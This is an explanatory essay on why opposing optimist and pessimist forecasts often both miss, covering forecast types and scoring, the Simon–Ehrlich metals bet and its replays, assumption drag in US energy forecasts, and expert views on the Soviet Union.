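# Why rival optimist and pessimist forecasts often both miss what happens

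## What it means for two rival forecasts both to miss

Public arguments about the future tend to split into a camp that expects things to go well and a camp that expects ruin. Ecologists, economists, energy analysts, scholars of the Soviet Union and epidemiologists have all had such arguments, and one about artificial intelligence is going on now. What happens often matches neither forecast. How often depends a good deal on what counts as a miss, and people who say "both sides were wrong" can mean at least four different things.

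The early argument over nuclear weapons is an example. In 1960 the New York Times printed on its front page a warning from the British novelist C. P. Snow that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their armaments. A few years earlier the Eisenhower administration had pressed for the bomb to be treated as one more munition. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to get rid of the "taboo" on its use, and President Eisenhower saw no reason not to use it on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". The powers made no drastic cuts in the 1960s and no nuclear war came, but the weapons did not become ordinary either. According to the economist Schelling (2005), in his Nobel lecture *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, governments drifted into an unwritten convention of keeping the weapons but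 not using them, which had by then lasted six decades. The two sides do not match perfectly, since Schelling takes Eisenhower's remark as more of an exhortation than a policy decision. Still, Snow did not account for the taboo, and Dulles saw it forming but thought he could remove it.

The best-known remark on the pattern comes from the English journalist G. K. Chesterton, who wrote in the Illustrated London News of 17 April 1926 that "the promises are never fulfilled and the threats are never fulfilled." Chesterton (1926) then imagined two weather prophets, one certain of sunshine and the other of fog, and a snowstorm that buries them both. The snowstorm example is more useful than the quoted claim, since plenty of promises and threats do come true.

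### Kinds of forecast

A point forecast is a single predicted value or event with no probability attached. One example, from CAWCR's *Forecast types*, a guide for people who check weather forecasts, is "18C tomorrow". That forecast misses if tomorrow is 21 degrees. Strictly speaking, it also misses at 18.5, so anyone who grades point forecasts of a quantity has to decide how large an error to accept, and should decide before the outcome is known. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting thinks forecasts should ideally be probabilities, but concedes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that decisions, reporting rules and habit keep up the demand for single numbers.

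A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of each outcome, so one outcome alone rarely proves it wrong. If a commentator puts the chance of a disaster by 2030 at 20% and none happens, the commentator had given that result an 80% chance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, and his co-author Dan Gardner call the mistake of counting such a forecast as a failure the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy". SuperSummary's study guide to their book gives the example of a meteorologist who announces a 70% chance of rain. That forecast also gives a 30% chance of no rain, so a dry day does not refute it. A speaker in Metacast's podcast transcript *How to Forecast the Future* points out that a single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

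A year without disaster is weak evidence against a commentator who put the chance of disaster at 20%. Suppose a rival had put it at 1%. The rival gave the actual outcome a 99% chance and the commentator gave it 80%, so the evidence favours the rival by a factor of 99/80, or about 1.24. If the two had disagreed in the same way about ten unconnected dangers and none had struck, the factor would be about 8. Someone with good reasons for the 20% should hardly change their estimate after one case, but should start to doubt their forecasts after ten.

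This is why a probabilistic forecaster should be judged on many forecasts. She is well calibrated if her stated chances match the frequencies, so that things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If she puts fifty unconnected dangers at 20% each, roughly ten should arrive. She is an alarmist if none do, and far too relaxed if thirty do. Each forecast can also be scored as it comes due. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, graded the entrants in its forecasting tournaments with the Brier score. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* defines this as the sum of the squared gaps between the stated chances and the outcome, counting what happened as 1 and what did not as 0. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The commentator who said 20% scores 0.08 if no disaster comes (0.2 squared, twice) and 1.28 if one does. Someone who had said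 90% would score 1.62 after the quiet year. The quiet year strictly refuted neither forecast, but the 90% warning gets a much worse score.

A forecast can't miss if it uses vague words such as *could* and *may* instead of numbers. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* explains that pundits who use these words can claim credit if the event happens and, if it doesn't, say they only called it possible. When Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed 1,700 people about such phrases, most took a "real possibility" to mean a probability between about 20% and 80%. Two rival camps that both predict a "real possibility" may therefore not disagree at all.

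A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if some condition holds, such as "If nobody changes their behaviour, 100,000 people will fall ill." If people do change their behaviour and 20,000 fall ill, the forecast can't be judged right or wrong, because its condition wasn't met. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a question format on the forecasting site Metaculus in which users make one forecast for the case where another event happens and one for the case where it doesn't. Only one case occurs, so the other forecast is never tested. Snow's forecast was also conditional, but his condition, no drastic disarmament, held through the 1960s. Few forecasts can be refuted by a single outcome, but his could, because he had called the event a "certainty" and it didn't happen.

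A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which its authors need not think the likeliest. OTexts' textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* notes that each scenario in a set may have a low probability, and that forecasters often present a best, a middle and a worst case to show the range of outcomes. They are wrong if the future falls outside that whole range, but not merely because the worst case didn't happen. A scenario can become a prediction when people repeat it, though. On its climate portal, the World Bank distinguishes projections, which rest on assumptions that may not come true, from predictions, and adds that a projection becomes a prediction once somebody calls it "most likely".

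A numerical scenario can miss because its assumptions fail or because its projections are wrong even when the assumptions hold. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several modelling teams at a time to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four sets of assumptions, for instance about how many people would get vaccinated. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, later checked the assumptions and the projections separately. The assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until a virus variant that the scenarios had not anticipated took over. During the weeks when the assumptions held, the Hub's pooled 95% ranges contained the true number of cases 79% of the time, and the typical single model's ranges did so only about 40% of the time. The ranges were therefore much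 too narrow even when the assumptions were about right. Comparing only the projections with the outcome would not have separated this error from the effect of the variant.

### Four ways for two camps to miss

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, optimists and pessimists each make a point forecast of the population in ten years. The optimists say 140,000 and the pessimists say 60,000.

Suppose the count is 105,000. The optimists were 35,000 too high and the pessimists 45,000 too low, so the two forecasts bracket the outcome. People usually mean this when they say the truth lay somewhere in the middle. Here the average of the two forecasts would have been closer than either one, though that is not always the case.

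Suppose instead that the pessimists expect slow growth, to 115,000, while the optimists expect 140,000, and ten years later the town has 90,000 people. Both forecasts are too high, which makes this a same-side miss. The pessimists came closer, but they too expected growth, and the town shrank. Any compromise between the two forecasts would also have been too high. Disputes about remedies are prone to this kind of miss. In 1995 the criminologist James Alan Fox and the political scientist John DiIulio disagreed about how to head off a wave of teenage violence, as Zoglin reported for Time magazine in *Now for the Bad News*. Both expected the wave, but it did not come.

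A forecast can also get the number right for the wrong reasons. The optimists said 140,000 because they thought the town's factory would expand and bring in 40,000 workers and family members. Instead the factory shut and 10,000 people left, while 50,000 pensioners moved in for the cheap houses. The town has 140,000 people, as the optimists said, but its new schools are half empty and it has far too few clinics, because the council planned around the optimists' reasons as well as their number. Whether this counts as a hit or a miss depends on what the forecast was for, since it was good enough for an insurer who needed only the headcount.

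In the fourth case, the outcome differs in kind from both forecasts, on a question that neither camp asked. The register still shows 100,000 names, but city people have bought half the houses for weekends and holidays. On a Tuesday in January 50,000 people sleep in the town, and on a Saturday in August 170,000 do. The water company can no longer plan from the figure that the camps argued about for ten years. A grader who only compared the numbers would class this as bracketing, because 100,000 lies between 60,000 and 140,000, and would miss the only thing about the town that had changed. Chesterton's snowstorm and the nuclear taboo are also examples of this case. C. P. Snow expected the bombs to be used and Dulles wanted them to be usable, but over the next decades countries kept the weapons and developed habits of not using them.

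A real dispute can fall under more than one of these descriptions, and the choice between them is partly the grader's.

### How the question decides the grade

If the town ends up with 118,000 people, whether the original forecasts of 140,000 and 60,000 both missed depends on the question they were meant to answer. If the question was how many people would live there, give or take 10,000, both camps were wrong, the optimists by 22,000 and the pessimists by 58,000. If it was whether the town would grow or shrink, the optimists were right and the pessimists were wrong. If it was whether the town would need a second hospital, which the law requires once the population passes 120,000, the pessimists gave the council the right advice. Someone who chooses the question after the count is known can therefore choose which camp was right.

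Making more forecasts does not solve this problem. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset whose value averages 1 over the long run, and had three imaginary forecasters predict it a day ahead, 100,000 times. The "optimist" always predicted 5 and the "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and gave the true expected value each day. The statistician was clearly the most skilled of the three. Gneiting then scored them with common error measures, where a lower score is better.

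| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

Each of the three forecasters comes first under one of the three measures. Squared error penalizes large misses heavily, so the best single forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, which is what the statistician gave. Absolute error rewards the median instead. Since this asset has many small values and a few huge ones, its median lies well below its mean, and the pessimist narrowly wins. Relative error divides the miss by the forecast, so the same miss counts for less when the forecast is large, which favors the optimist. Gneiting recommends fixing the measure beforehand, or at least telling forecasters whether to report a mean, a median or something else. Rival camps in public debate almost never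 get such an instruction. If one side has been giving its average expectation and the other its worst plausible case, a single measure will treat at least one of them unfairly.

The choice of period matters in the same way. *Is optimism or pessimism correct?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a dinner party where everyone agreed that pessimists about the West had out-predicted optimists since about 2000. The post lists possible replies for the optimists, including that they had predicted better in the 1980s and 1990s and that the pessimists had failed to see how fast the internet would spread. The first reply judges the forecasts over a different period, and the second judges them on a different question.

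### Why it might happen

Both camps sometimes miss the outcome even when the question is fixed in advance, and there are three main explanations. The two sides may share an assumption that neither thinks to defend, so both forecasts fail if it is wrong. Confident, one-sided forecasters may get the attention, leaving the public to choose between two extremes while better-hedged forecasts go unheard. Or people may act on the forecasts and so bring about a future that neither camp described. The objection to all three is that one camp is often right or nearly right, and that double misses seem common mainly because people enjoy retelling them.

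## How the choice of measure and dates decided the Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, a pessimist about the world's resources, and the economist Julian Simon, an optimist, agreed in writing on a question, a measure and a date, which rival camps hardly ever do. Simon won in 1990. Scholars have since replayed the bet with other dates and measures, and Ehrlich wins many of the replays.

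People still disagree about the verdict. After Ehrlich died in March 2026, a friend's tribute, Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), argued that he had won in many respects. That December, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, criticised a eulogy for leaving out Ehrlich's support for coerced sterilisation in India.

### Two theories of scarcity

Ehrlich became famous with his 1968 best-seller, *The Population Bomb*. The book argued that every additional person needs food, fuel and materials, so a population that keeps growing will eventually need more than a finite Earth can supply. On Johnny Carson's television show, Ehrlich said that the world had 3.6 billion people, was adding about 70 million a year, and was already endangering the natural systems that provide its food (quoted by the radio station WFDD). The book warned of mass starvation (Nater 2026,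 *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing*), and Ehrlich expected huge famines in the 1970s and 1980s.

Famines struck particular countries, but Sabin (2013), in *Betting the Future of the Planet*, finds no population collapse and no broad famine caused by population outgrowing the food supply. Food production kept up with population, and life expectancy and incomes rose almost everywhere. Ehrlich did not think this refuted him. In 1994 he and his co-authors wrote that the population of 5.5 billion had clearly exceeded what the planet could sustain, and they put the best population size at 1.5 to 2 billion.

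Simon thought that population growth would make everyone richer in the long run. His article *Resources, Population, Environment* (1980) argued that food, energy and other resources were becoming less scarce, and that a larger population raises productivity. When a material runs short, its price rises, and HumanProgress' *Luck or insight* lists four ways people respond: they use less of it, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. Makers of billiard balls, for example, switched from ivory to an early plastic when ivory became expensive. Simon expected these responses to bring the price below its level before the shortage.

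Both theories are about the long run, and neither has a timetable. Simon allowed for temporary price spikes without saying how long they might last, and Ehrlich could accept years of cheap metal before depletion raised prices. Either man could therefore lose a bet on prices over ten years without being wrong about the larger question.

### The 1980 bet, step by step

Ehrlich had once said that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. Simon offered in the journal *Social Science Quarterly* to take that bet or, more realistically, to stake $10,000 that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run. His opponents could pick any material whose price was not controlled by a government, and any date more than a year away.

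Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted. Simon then cut the stake to $1,000, saying that only the principle mattered. The three scientists complained, though the smaller stake later saved them more than $5,000. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

The bet was on a hypothetical basket containing $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. In September 1990 the two sides would price the same quantities again and correct for inflation with the US Consumer Price Index. Simon would pay the difference if the basket had become more expensive, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if the basket had become cheaper. Only the total counted, so a big rise in one metal could outweigh falls in several others. The contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990.

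The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) reports that tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by around 20%. Nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The $576 settlement was probably in 1990 dollars, so it overstates the basket's loss in 1980 dollars. Our World in Data takes it to mean that the $1,000 basket lost $576 of its value, but the falls in the five metals average only about a third, and HumanProgress puts the real fall at 36%. A fall of a little over 36% is $363 in 1980 dollars. US consumer prices rose by almost 60% over the decade, which brings $363 to about $576.

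Ehrlich said that the result meant nothing. Meadows (1991) reported that Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is well so far. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but called that minor compared with the planet's declining ability to absorb human damage. According to the Legal Planet tribute, he later conceded in private that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how strongly markets could push commodity prices down.

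### Replaying the bet

The starting date helped Simon. According to Meadows, metal prices were at a peak in 1980 because an oil shock had just raised the cost of everything that takes a lot of energy to produce. Oil prices later plunged, and metal prices fell with them. The closing date also helped him, since nickel and chromium were still above their 1980 prices in 1989.

To test how much the dates mattered, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet from every possible starting year from 1900. Each time, they imagined spending equal amounts on the five metals and followed the basket's real price for ten years. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 ten-year windows (61.6%), with an average gain of 12.8% across all 99. He would also have won 50 of 84 windows of 25 years. The window he actually bet on was among the fifteen worst for his side. His best window was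 the last, from 1998 to 2008, which ended during a commodity boom.

The ninety-nine windows are weaker evidence than ninety-nine independent bets would be, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten years. The period holds only ten decades that do not overlap, and winning about six of ten could easily happen by chance.

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data scored each metal separately, comparing its price at the start and end of each calendar decade since 1900. Simon and Ehrlich each won about half the time. Over the whole period, the five metals' inflation-adjusted prices ended roughly where they had been in 1900, with chromium a partial exception, even though yearly world output had grown about 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. These results brought Ritchie closer to Simon's view, whereas Kiel and colleagues concluded that Simon had been lucky.

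A simplified example shows how Ehrlich could win most of the bets on metals whose prices ended up where they started. Suppose there are only two metals, one at $1 a pound and the other at $2, and they swap prices every ten years. A buyer who puts $100 into each gets 100 pounds of the cheap metal and 50 pounds of the expensive one. Ten years later the first lot is worth $200 and the second $50, so a basket that cost $200 is worth $250, and Ehrlich wins by 25%. The buyer splits the money equally again, the prices swap back, and Ehrlich wins by 25% again. He can win every decade for a century while neither metal gets scarcer. Scoring the metals one by one would give an even split, with one rise and one fall each decade.

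Real prices are less regular, but the same two effects apply. A $200 stake gains $200 if the price doubles but loses only $100 if it halves. Equal spending also buys more of whichever metals are cheap, and those have further to rise if prices tend to return to an old level. The average gain of 12.8% is therefore compatible with flat long-run prices and is poor evidence of growing scarcity. The boom before 2008 probably also explains part of the gain. In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Emmett and Grabowski analysed the bet as a short sale, in which Simon sold a basket of metals that he would have to buy back in ten years. They concluded that, with a careful choice of metals and amounts, Ehrlich should win more often than not.

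Writing for HumanProgress, Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy used a different measure, the hours of work needed to buy the basket of metals. They calculated it by dividing the metals' prices by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers. On this measure, Simon would have won 54.2% of the ten-year bets between 1900 and 2019. His share rose to 69.9% when they applied the war clause and dropped bets that ended in years when they counted the United States as at war. Over the whole period, the working time needed to buy the basket fell by 87%.

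| Replay | Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Equal-dollar basket, adjusted for inflation, every starting year | 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, adjusted for inflation, by calendar decade | Since 1900 | About half each |
| HumanProgress | Basket in hours of blue-collar work | 1900–2019 | Simon wins 54.2% |
| HumanProgress | The same, without war years | 1900–2019 | Simon wins 69.9% |

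The price of metals in hours of work is a good measure of whether people can afford them, but a weaker measure of whether they are running out, because wages rose over the century for many reasons unrelated to mining. If the real price of copper doubled while real wages tripled, workers could buy more copper than before, even though copper had become more expensive relative to other goods. The 1980 contract specified inflation-adjusted prices, and by that measure Simon's advantage disappears.

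### The fifteen wagers that Simon refused

In May 1995 Simon renewed his challenge to environmentalists in the San Francisco Chronicle. The Scientist's *Notebook* reported that he invited them to bet on whether "any trend pertaining to material human welfare" would get worse. Collins (2011), in *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*, quotes a bolder claim from the same newspaper, that every measure of material and environmental welfare had improved in the United States and worldwide. Three days after the challenge, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each of fifteen trends between 1994 and 2004.

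Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* reprints the list of wagers. In five of them, they bet on a warmer world, more carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and ground-level ozone, and more sulphur dioxide from Asia. In another five, they bet on less cropland, soil, firewood and ocean fish per person, and smaller rice and wheat harvests per person. They also expected less virgin tropical forest, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, falling sperm counts and a wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

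Simon turned down all fifteen proposed measures. He said it was as if he had predicted better athletic performances at the Olympics and his opponents insisted on betting on the state of the track or the weather. He wanted to bet on human welfare, and suggested life expectancy, mortality, food supply and prices, fish consumption including farmed fish, and deaths from skin cancer, which would reflect damage to the ozone layer. He also objected that government policy caused some of the problems on the list, and thought that people clean up their surroundings as they get richer.

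Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) calculated in *Care to Wager Again?* that by 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the fifteen bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With more recent figures, Ehrlich and Schneider would win nine and Simon three, again with three uncertain. One reason for the change is that AIDS deaths, which were higher in 2004 than in 1994 as Ehrlich and Schneider had predicted, later fell steeply.

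Some of those eleven wins are weak evidence that life was getting worse. Cropland per person almost has to shrink when population grows, so the three scholars awarded that bet to Ehrlich and Schneider by logic, without a direct measure of fertile land. People burn less firewood as they get richer. The ocean catch per person did fall, but Geloso pointed out in an article for AIER, an American economic research institute, that fish farms had helped raise the total supply of fish and seafood per person by 27% since 1994.

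Simon would have won nearly all the bets he preferred. Worldwide, life expectancy was 66.1 years in 1994. By 2004 it had reached 68.7 years, and by 2018 it was 72.6. Calories per person also increased. He would have lost only on skin cancer, where age-adjusted rates rose slightly. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely bore out his optimism.

That conclusion depends on accepting Simon's list. His measures record how people are doing now. Several trends on the other list, such as carbon dioxide, build up for decades before they do most of their harm, so both lists can be accurate about the same ten years. Collins adds that athletes can break records on a bad track and still run slower than they would have on a good one. Clean air and a stable climate also have no market price, as the Legal Planet tribute stresses, so their scarcity does not by itself set off the response that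 Simon's theory relies on. Simon could fairly say that many of the fifteen trends were not about welfare. But if he really claimed that every measure of *environmental* welfare was improving, his position was weaker, because several plainly were not.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who sides with Simon, argues in *Truth Serum*, on Bet On It, that anyone can propose terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent will accept them. In Caplan's view, a bet is informative because both sides agree beforehand that the measure is fair. By that standard, the eleven wins count for little, and so do Simon's wins on life expectancy and food, since his opponents never agreed to those measures either.

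### What the prices did, and what a bet can settle

Adjusted for inflation, the prices of the five metals swung widely, often for ten years or more at a time, around a level not very different from that of 1900, while miners produced many times more metal. Sabin describes a cycle in which scarcity raises prices, high prices attract investment and new methods, and these lead to a glut. A forecast that growing demand would exhaust the metals and steadily raise their prices would have been too high, and a forecast of steadily falling prices would have been too low. Simon came closer than Ehrlich. His written challenge said only that costs would not rise in the long run, and for these metals they mostly didn't. His stronger claim, that each shortage leaves prices lower than before, holds for these metals when prices are measured in hours of work but not in inflation-adjusted dollars.

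A single bet was unlikely to reveal that pattern. Kiel and colleagues' figures imply that a basket like Ehrlich's can rise in price in about 60% of ten-year periods even if its metals have no lasting upward trend. The 1990 result would therefore have been weak evidence about depletion whoever won. Neither man stated a probability, but if Ehrlich's theory had given the basket a 30% chance of getting cheaper by 1990 and Simon's had given it 50%, the result would have favoured Simon's theory by a factor of only 1.7. The absence of the famines Ehrlich predicted is much stronger evidence against him, but nobody had bet on whether they would happen.

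Optimists have lost some similar bets and won others. In 1996 Simon bet that timber would get cheaper over five years, but he paid up in 1997 because he expected to lose. In 2005 the investment banker Matthew Simmons bet that oil, then about $65 a barrel, would average above $200 in 2010, but it averaged $80.

Bets can still make people state their views more carefully. Caplan notes that Ehrlich predicted mass starvation when nothing was at stake, but offered fifteen fairly mild claims when he had to put up money. Simon may have become more careful too. In a 1996 article in *Resources and Population*, he wrote that "almost every" measure of human welfare was improving, whereas the newspaper had quoted him a year earlier as saying "every".

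But losing seldom changes anyone's mind. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen bet $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record by three separate measures. He won within six months, and his opponent, Hugh Ellsaesser, said that Hansen had "lucked out". Bet On It's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?* reproduces a passage in which the Ehrlichs called bets a poor way to settle disputes about the human future.

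Meadows set out the argument that Ehrlich had bet on the wrong thing, because prices barely reflect physical depletion until a resource is nearly gone. A more direct test would track the quality of mined ore, the capital needed to produce a tonne of metal, or the effort needed to find the next deposit. Meadows said in 1991 that such figures were hard to find.

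## The view that both camps share an assumption that fails

Simon and Ehrlich disagreed about whether metal prices would rise or fall, but both expected a lasting trend. Over the century, inflation-adjusted prices mostly fluctuated around their old level. One explanation of why opposing forecasts both miss generalises from cases like this. It holds that opponents argue about the point that divides them, and neither can win by attacking a premise both accept, so nobody tests that premise. If it is false, both forecasts fail, however well each camp has answered the other.

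At its strongest, the view holds that an assumption both camps share can cause larger forecast errors than the one they dispute. Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy a year, and two camps forecast its annual use 28 years ahead. The optimists expect the economy to grow by 4% a year and the pessimists expect 2.5%. Both assume that a dollar of output will always need the same amount of energy, so the optimists forecast 300 units and the pessimists 200. The economy actually grows by 3% a year, while the energy needed per dollar falls by 2% a year, so the country ends up using about 130 units. Economic growth fell between the two forecasts, but both camps greatly overestimated energy use. Averaging their energy forecasts would have given 250 units, nearly twice the actual figure.

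Analysts may also trust a claim because opposing sides both accept it, even though both may have taken it from the same textbooks and data. In the argument over AI, people who want faster development and people who fear disaster mostly agree that very powerful systems are coming.

### Assumption drag

In *Forecasting* (1978), the policy scholar William Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of American population, economics, energy, transport and technology. He called one version of the problem *assumption drag*, meaning forecasters' reliance on outdated core assumptions. A core assumption is a basic belief about how the thing being forecast behaves, for instance that energy use rises in step with the economy.

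The shared assumption is hard to give up because it has usually been true for a long time. When the world changes, the data that contradict it arrive late and at first look like a bad year or two. Adding two unusual years to a model fitted to 25 years of data barely changes it. Light (1985), in *Social Security and the Politics of Assumptions*, counted assumption drag, the continued use of outdated assumptions, among four reasons why forecasts for the US public pension system had gone wrong. Politics was another, and it can reinforce assumption drag because an official who needs a certain forecast has little reason to question the assumption behind it.

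Better models do not prevent assumption drag, because a model only works out what follows from its assumptions, however many equations it has. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) give an example in *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of old forecasts of US energy use. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, had spent years and millions of dollars on projections of future energy supply. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, reproduced the results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of the study's main input assumptions. The review also cites a comparison of electricity companies' forecasts from 1972 to 1982. Econometric models, which estimate statistically how demand depends on factors such as price and income, did no better in any sector than extending the trend or using judgement.

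Economic forecasts provide a rough measure of how much assumptions matter. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) collected forecasts of Germany's GDP, together with the assumptions that the forecasters had published. More than 75% of the squared errors in the forecasts moved together with squared errors in the assumptions. Perfect assumptions would have cut the typical error by about a quarter, from 1.52% to 1.13%. Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025), in *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, later found that standard regressions understate the influence of such assumptions, especially those about world trade. These calculations only cover assumptions that forecasters wrote down and could check, so they can't measure the effect of a belief that no forecaster recorded.

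In a passage that Craig and colleagues quote, Ascher complained that forecasters had no decent guidelines for choosing a method in advance and could only show afterwards which one would have worked. He thought short-range forecasts might improve, but expected sudden social changes to keep making long-range ones wrong.

### Forecasts of American energy use in 2000

For several decades before 1973, US energy use rose in step with GDP. In 1972 Walter Dupree and James West of the Interior Department extended that pattern, with energy use growing 3.6% a year, and forecast that the country would use 201 exajoules (billion billion joules) in 2000. In 1973 Arab oil producers imposed an embargo, prices jumped, and Americans began to use energy more efficiently. Actual use in 2000 was 103 exajoules, which means it grew a little over 1% a year from the 1972 level implied by the forecast.

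In 1975 Dupree revised the forecast to 172 exajoules to allow for higher prices and new government policies. The revision removed 29 exajoules of an error that turned out to be 98. This looks like assumption drag, though nobody in 1975 could be sure that the break with the past would last. By 1979 there was more evidence, yet the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson still forecast 168. Their price assumptions, about $25 a barrel for oil and 6 cents a kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2000 dollars, were close to the actual averages. Later researchers found that models of this kind produce the right consumption for 2000 only when given prices several times higher than the real ones. The models badly underestimated how far people would cut their energy use at a given price, partly because they could not represent technology that improves in response to prices.

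| Forecast | Year made | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute | 1963 | 141 | 37% too high |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 | 95% too high |
| Dupree's revision | 1975 | 172 | 67% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% too high |
| Actual use | | 103 | |

The oldest forecast in the table came closest because two errors cancelled out. Resources for the Future had expected steady growth from 1960 on. Demand grew faster than that in the 1960s and much more slowly after the embargo, so the forecast was about right for 1980. It then became steadily worse, so checking it only in 1980 would have made the method look better than it was. Hans Landsberg, the study's lead author, later wrote that a forecaster "is a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

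When Craig and colleagues charted dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, the true figure lay at the very bottom of the range. The forecasts differed widely, but most wrongly assumed both that the economy would keep growing at its post-war pace and that energy use would grow along with it.

The electricity industry and its supporters made similar assumptions. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted utilities to order nuclear plants, projected sustained growth in electricity demand. Chauncey Starr, who later led the utilities' research institute, noticed that the share of the country's energy used to make electricity had been rising by 2.6% a year, and extended the trend to 50% in 2000. The actual share that year was 33%. The trend could not have continued indefinitely, since it would have taken the share to 100% around 2027.

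People who feared shortages often also assumed that demand would rise. In 1977 an international study group, the Workshop on Alternative Energy Strategies, warned of long-term gaps between supply and demand, while nuclear planners promised to fill such gaps. They disagreed about whether supply could keep up, but far fewer people asked whether demand would grow so much.

### The man who rejected the premise

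The physicist Amory Lovins was one who did ask. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1976, he described a "soft path" on which the United States would use energy much more efficiently and shift from fossil and nuclear fuels to renewable sources. According to Craig and colleagues, this path almost exactly matched total energy use at the end of the century, so by the usual way of grading forecasts, one camp was right.

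Lovins's path was right about total energy use at one date. On his path, energy use was already falling by 2000, whereas actual use had risen by 1.7% a year through the 1990s, from 87 to 103 exajoules. The two lines crossed near 2000, which everyone had chosen because it was a round number. Lovins was also far off on the sources of that energy. His path for 2000 had no nuclear power and a large contribution from renewables, but nuclear plants were still running, renewables supplied only a small share, and the country got most of its energy from oil and gas.

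Lovins was describing a scenario to show that a low-energy future was feasible and preferable, so the scenario shouldn't be judged as a prediction, either for its wrong mix of sources or for its near-perfect total. He does deserve credit for basing the total on engineering estimates of how much energy better buildings and machines could save, because greater efficiency was the main thing the official forecasters had missed.

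Lovins and his opponents may still have shared a premise. Both presented the amount of energy used and its source as linked. The official future combined high demand with many nuclear plants, while Lovins's combined low demand with renewables. In the event, demand was low and was met mainly with fossil fuels. Neither camp had much reason to describe this outcome, so a reader who considered only their two futures would have missed it.

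Lovins's article also counts against the idea that nobody examines shared premises. Around 1980 researchers asked close to 200 energy experts to grade a set of energy studies, and sorted the experts into "traditionalists", who favoured growth and nuclear power, and "reformists", who favoured conservation and renewables. Both groups gave Lovins an A for media attention. The reformists gave the quality of his analysis an A minus, while the traditionalists, who knew of his attack on their premise, gave it an E, the lowest grade.

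Premises can also change fairly quickly. Traditionalists gave the Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project, which called for conservation in 1974, a D for quality. Yet the researchers who ran the survey wrote that the project's heresy had become the new orthodoxy within four years.

### The Soviet Union in the 1980s

In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock was following an angry debate about where the Soviet Union was heading. Three elderly leaders were dead or dying, and Mikhail Gorbachev was about to take power. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that liberals feared Ronald Reagan would escalate the conflict to nuclear confrontation. They thought his pressure would drive Soviet leaders back towards Stalinist methods. Conservatives tended to agree with Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, who regarded the Soviet Union as a totalitarian system that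 would reproduce itself indefinitely. They thought the West could contain and deter it but not expect it to change.

After Gorbachev took office, the argument turned to reform. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) describes a mostly liberal group that saw him as an earnest reformer who could change the Soviet Union and hold it together for a while. Another group, mostly conservative, thought the system was immune to reform and losing its legitimacy. The reforms went much further than the conservatives had expected. The state broke up in 1991, only a few years after the liberals had hoped to see it renewed.

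Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, write that the political Right and much of the Left shared the assumption that a Communist regime was almost certain not to break down from within. The Right saw an oppressive regime with many opponents and an overwhelming apparatus for crushing them, while much of the Left saw a distorted attempt at socialism that was no military threat. An essay on the website Berfrois makes the same point about 1985, when observers disagreed about how deep the system's problems went but none thought they threatened its survival, at least in the near term.

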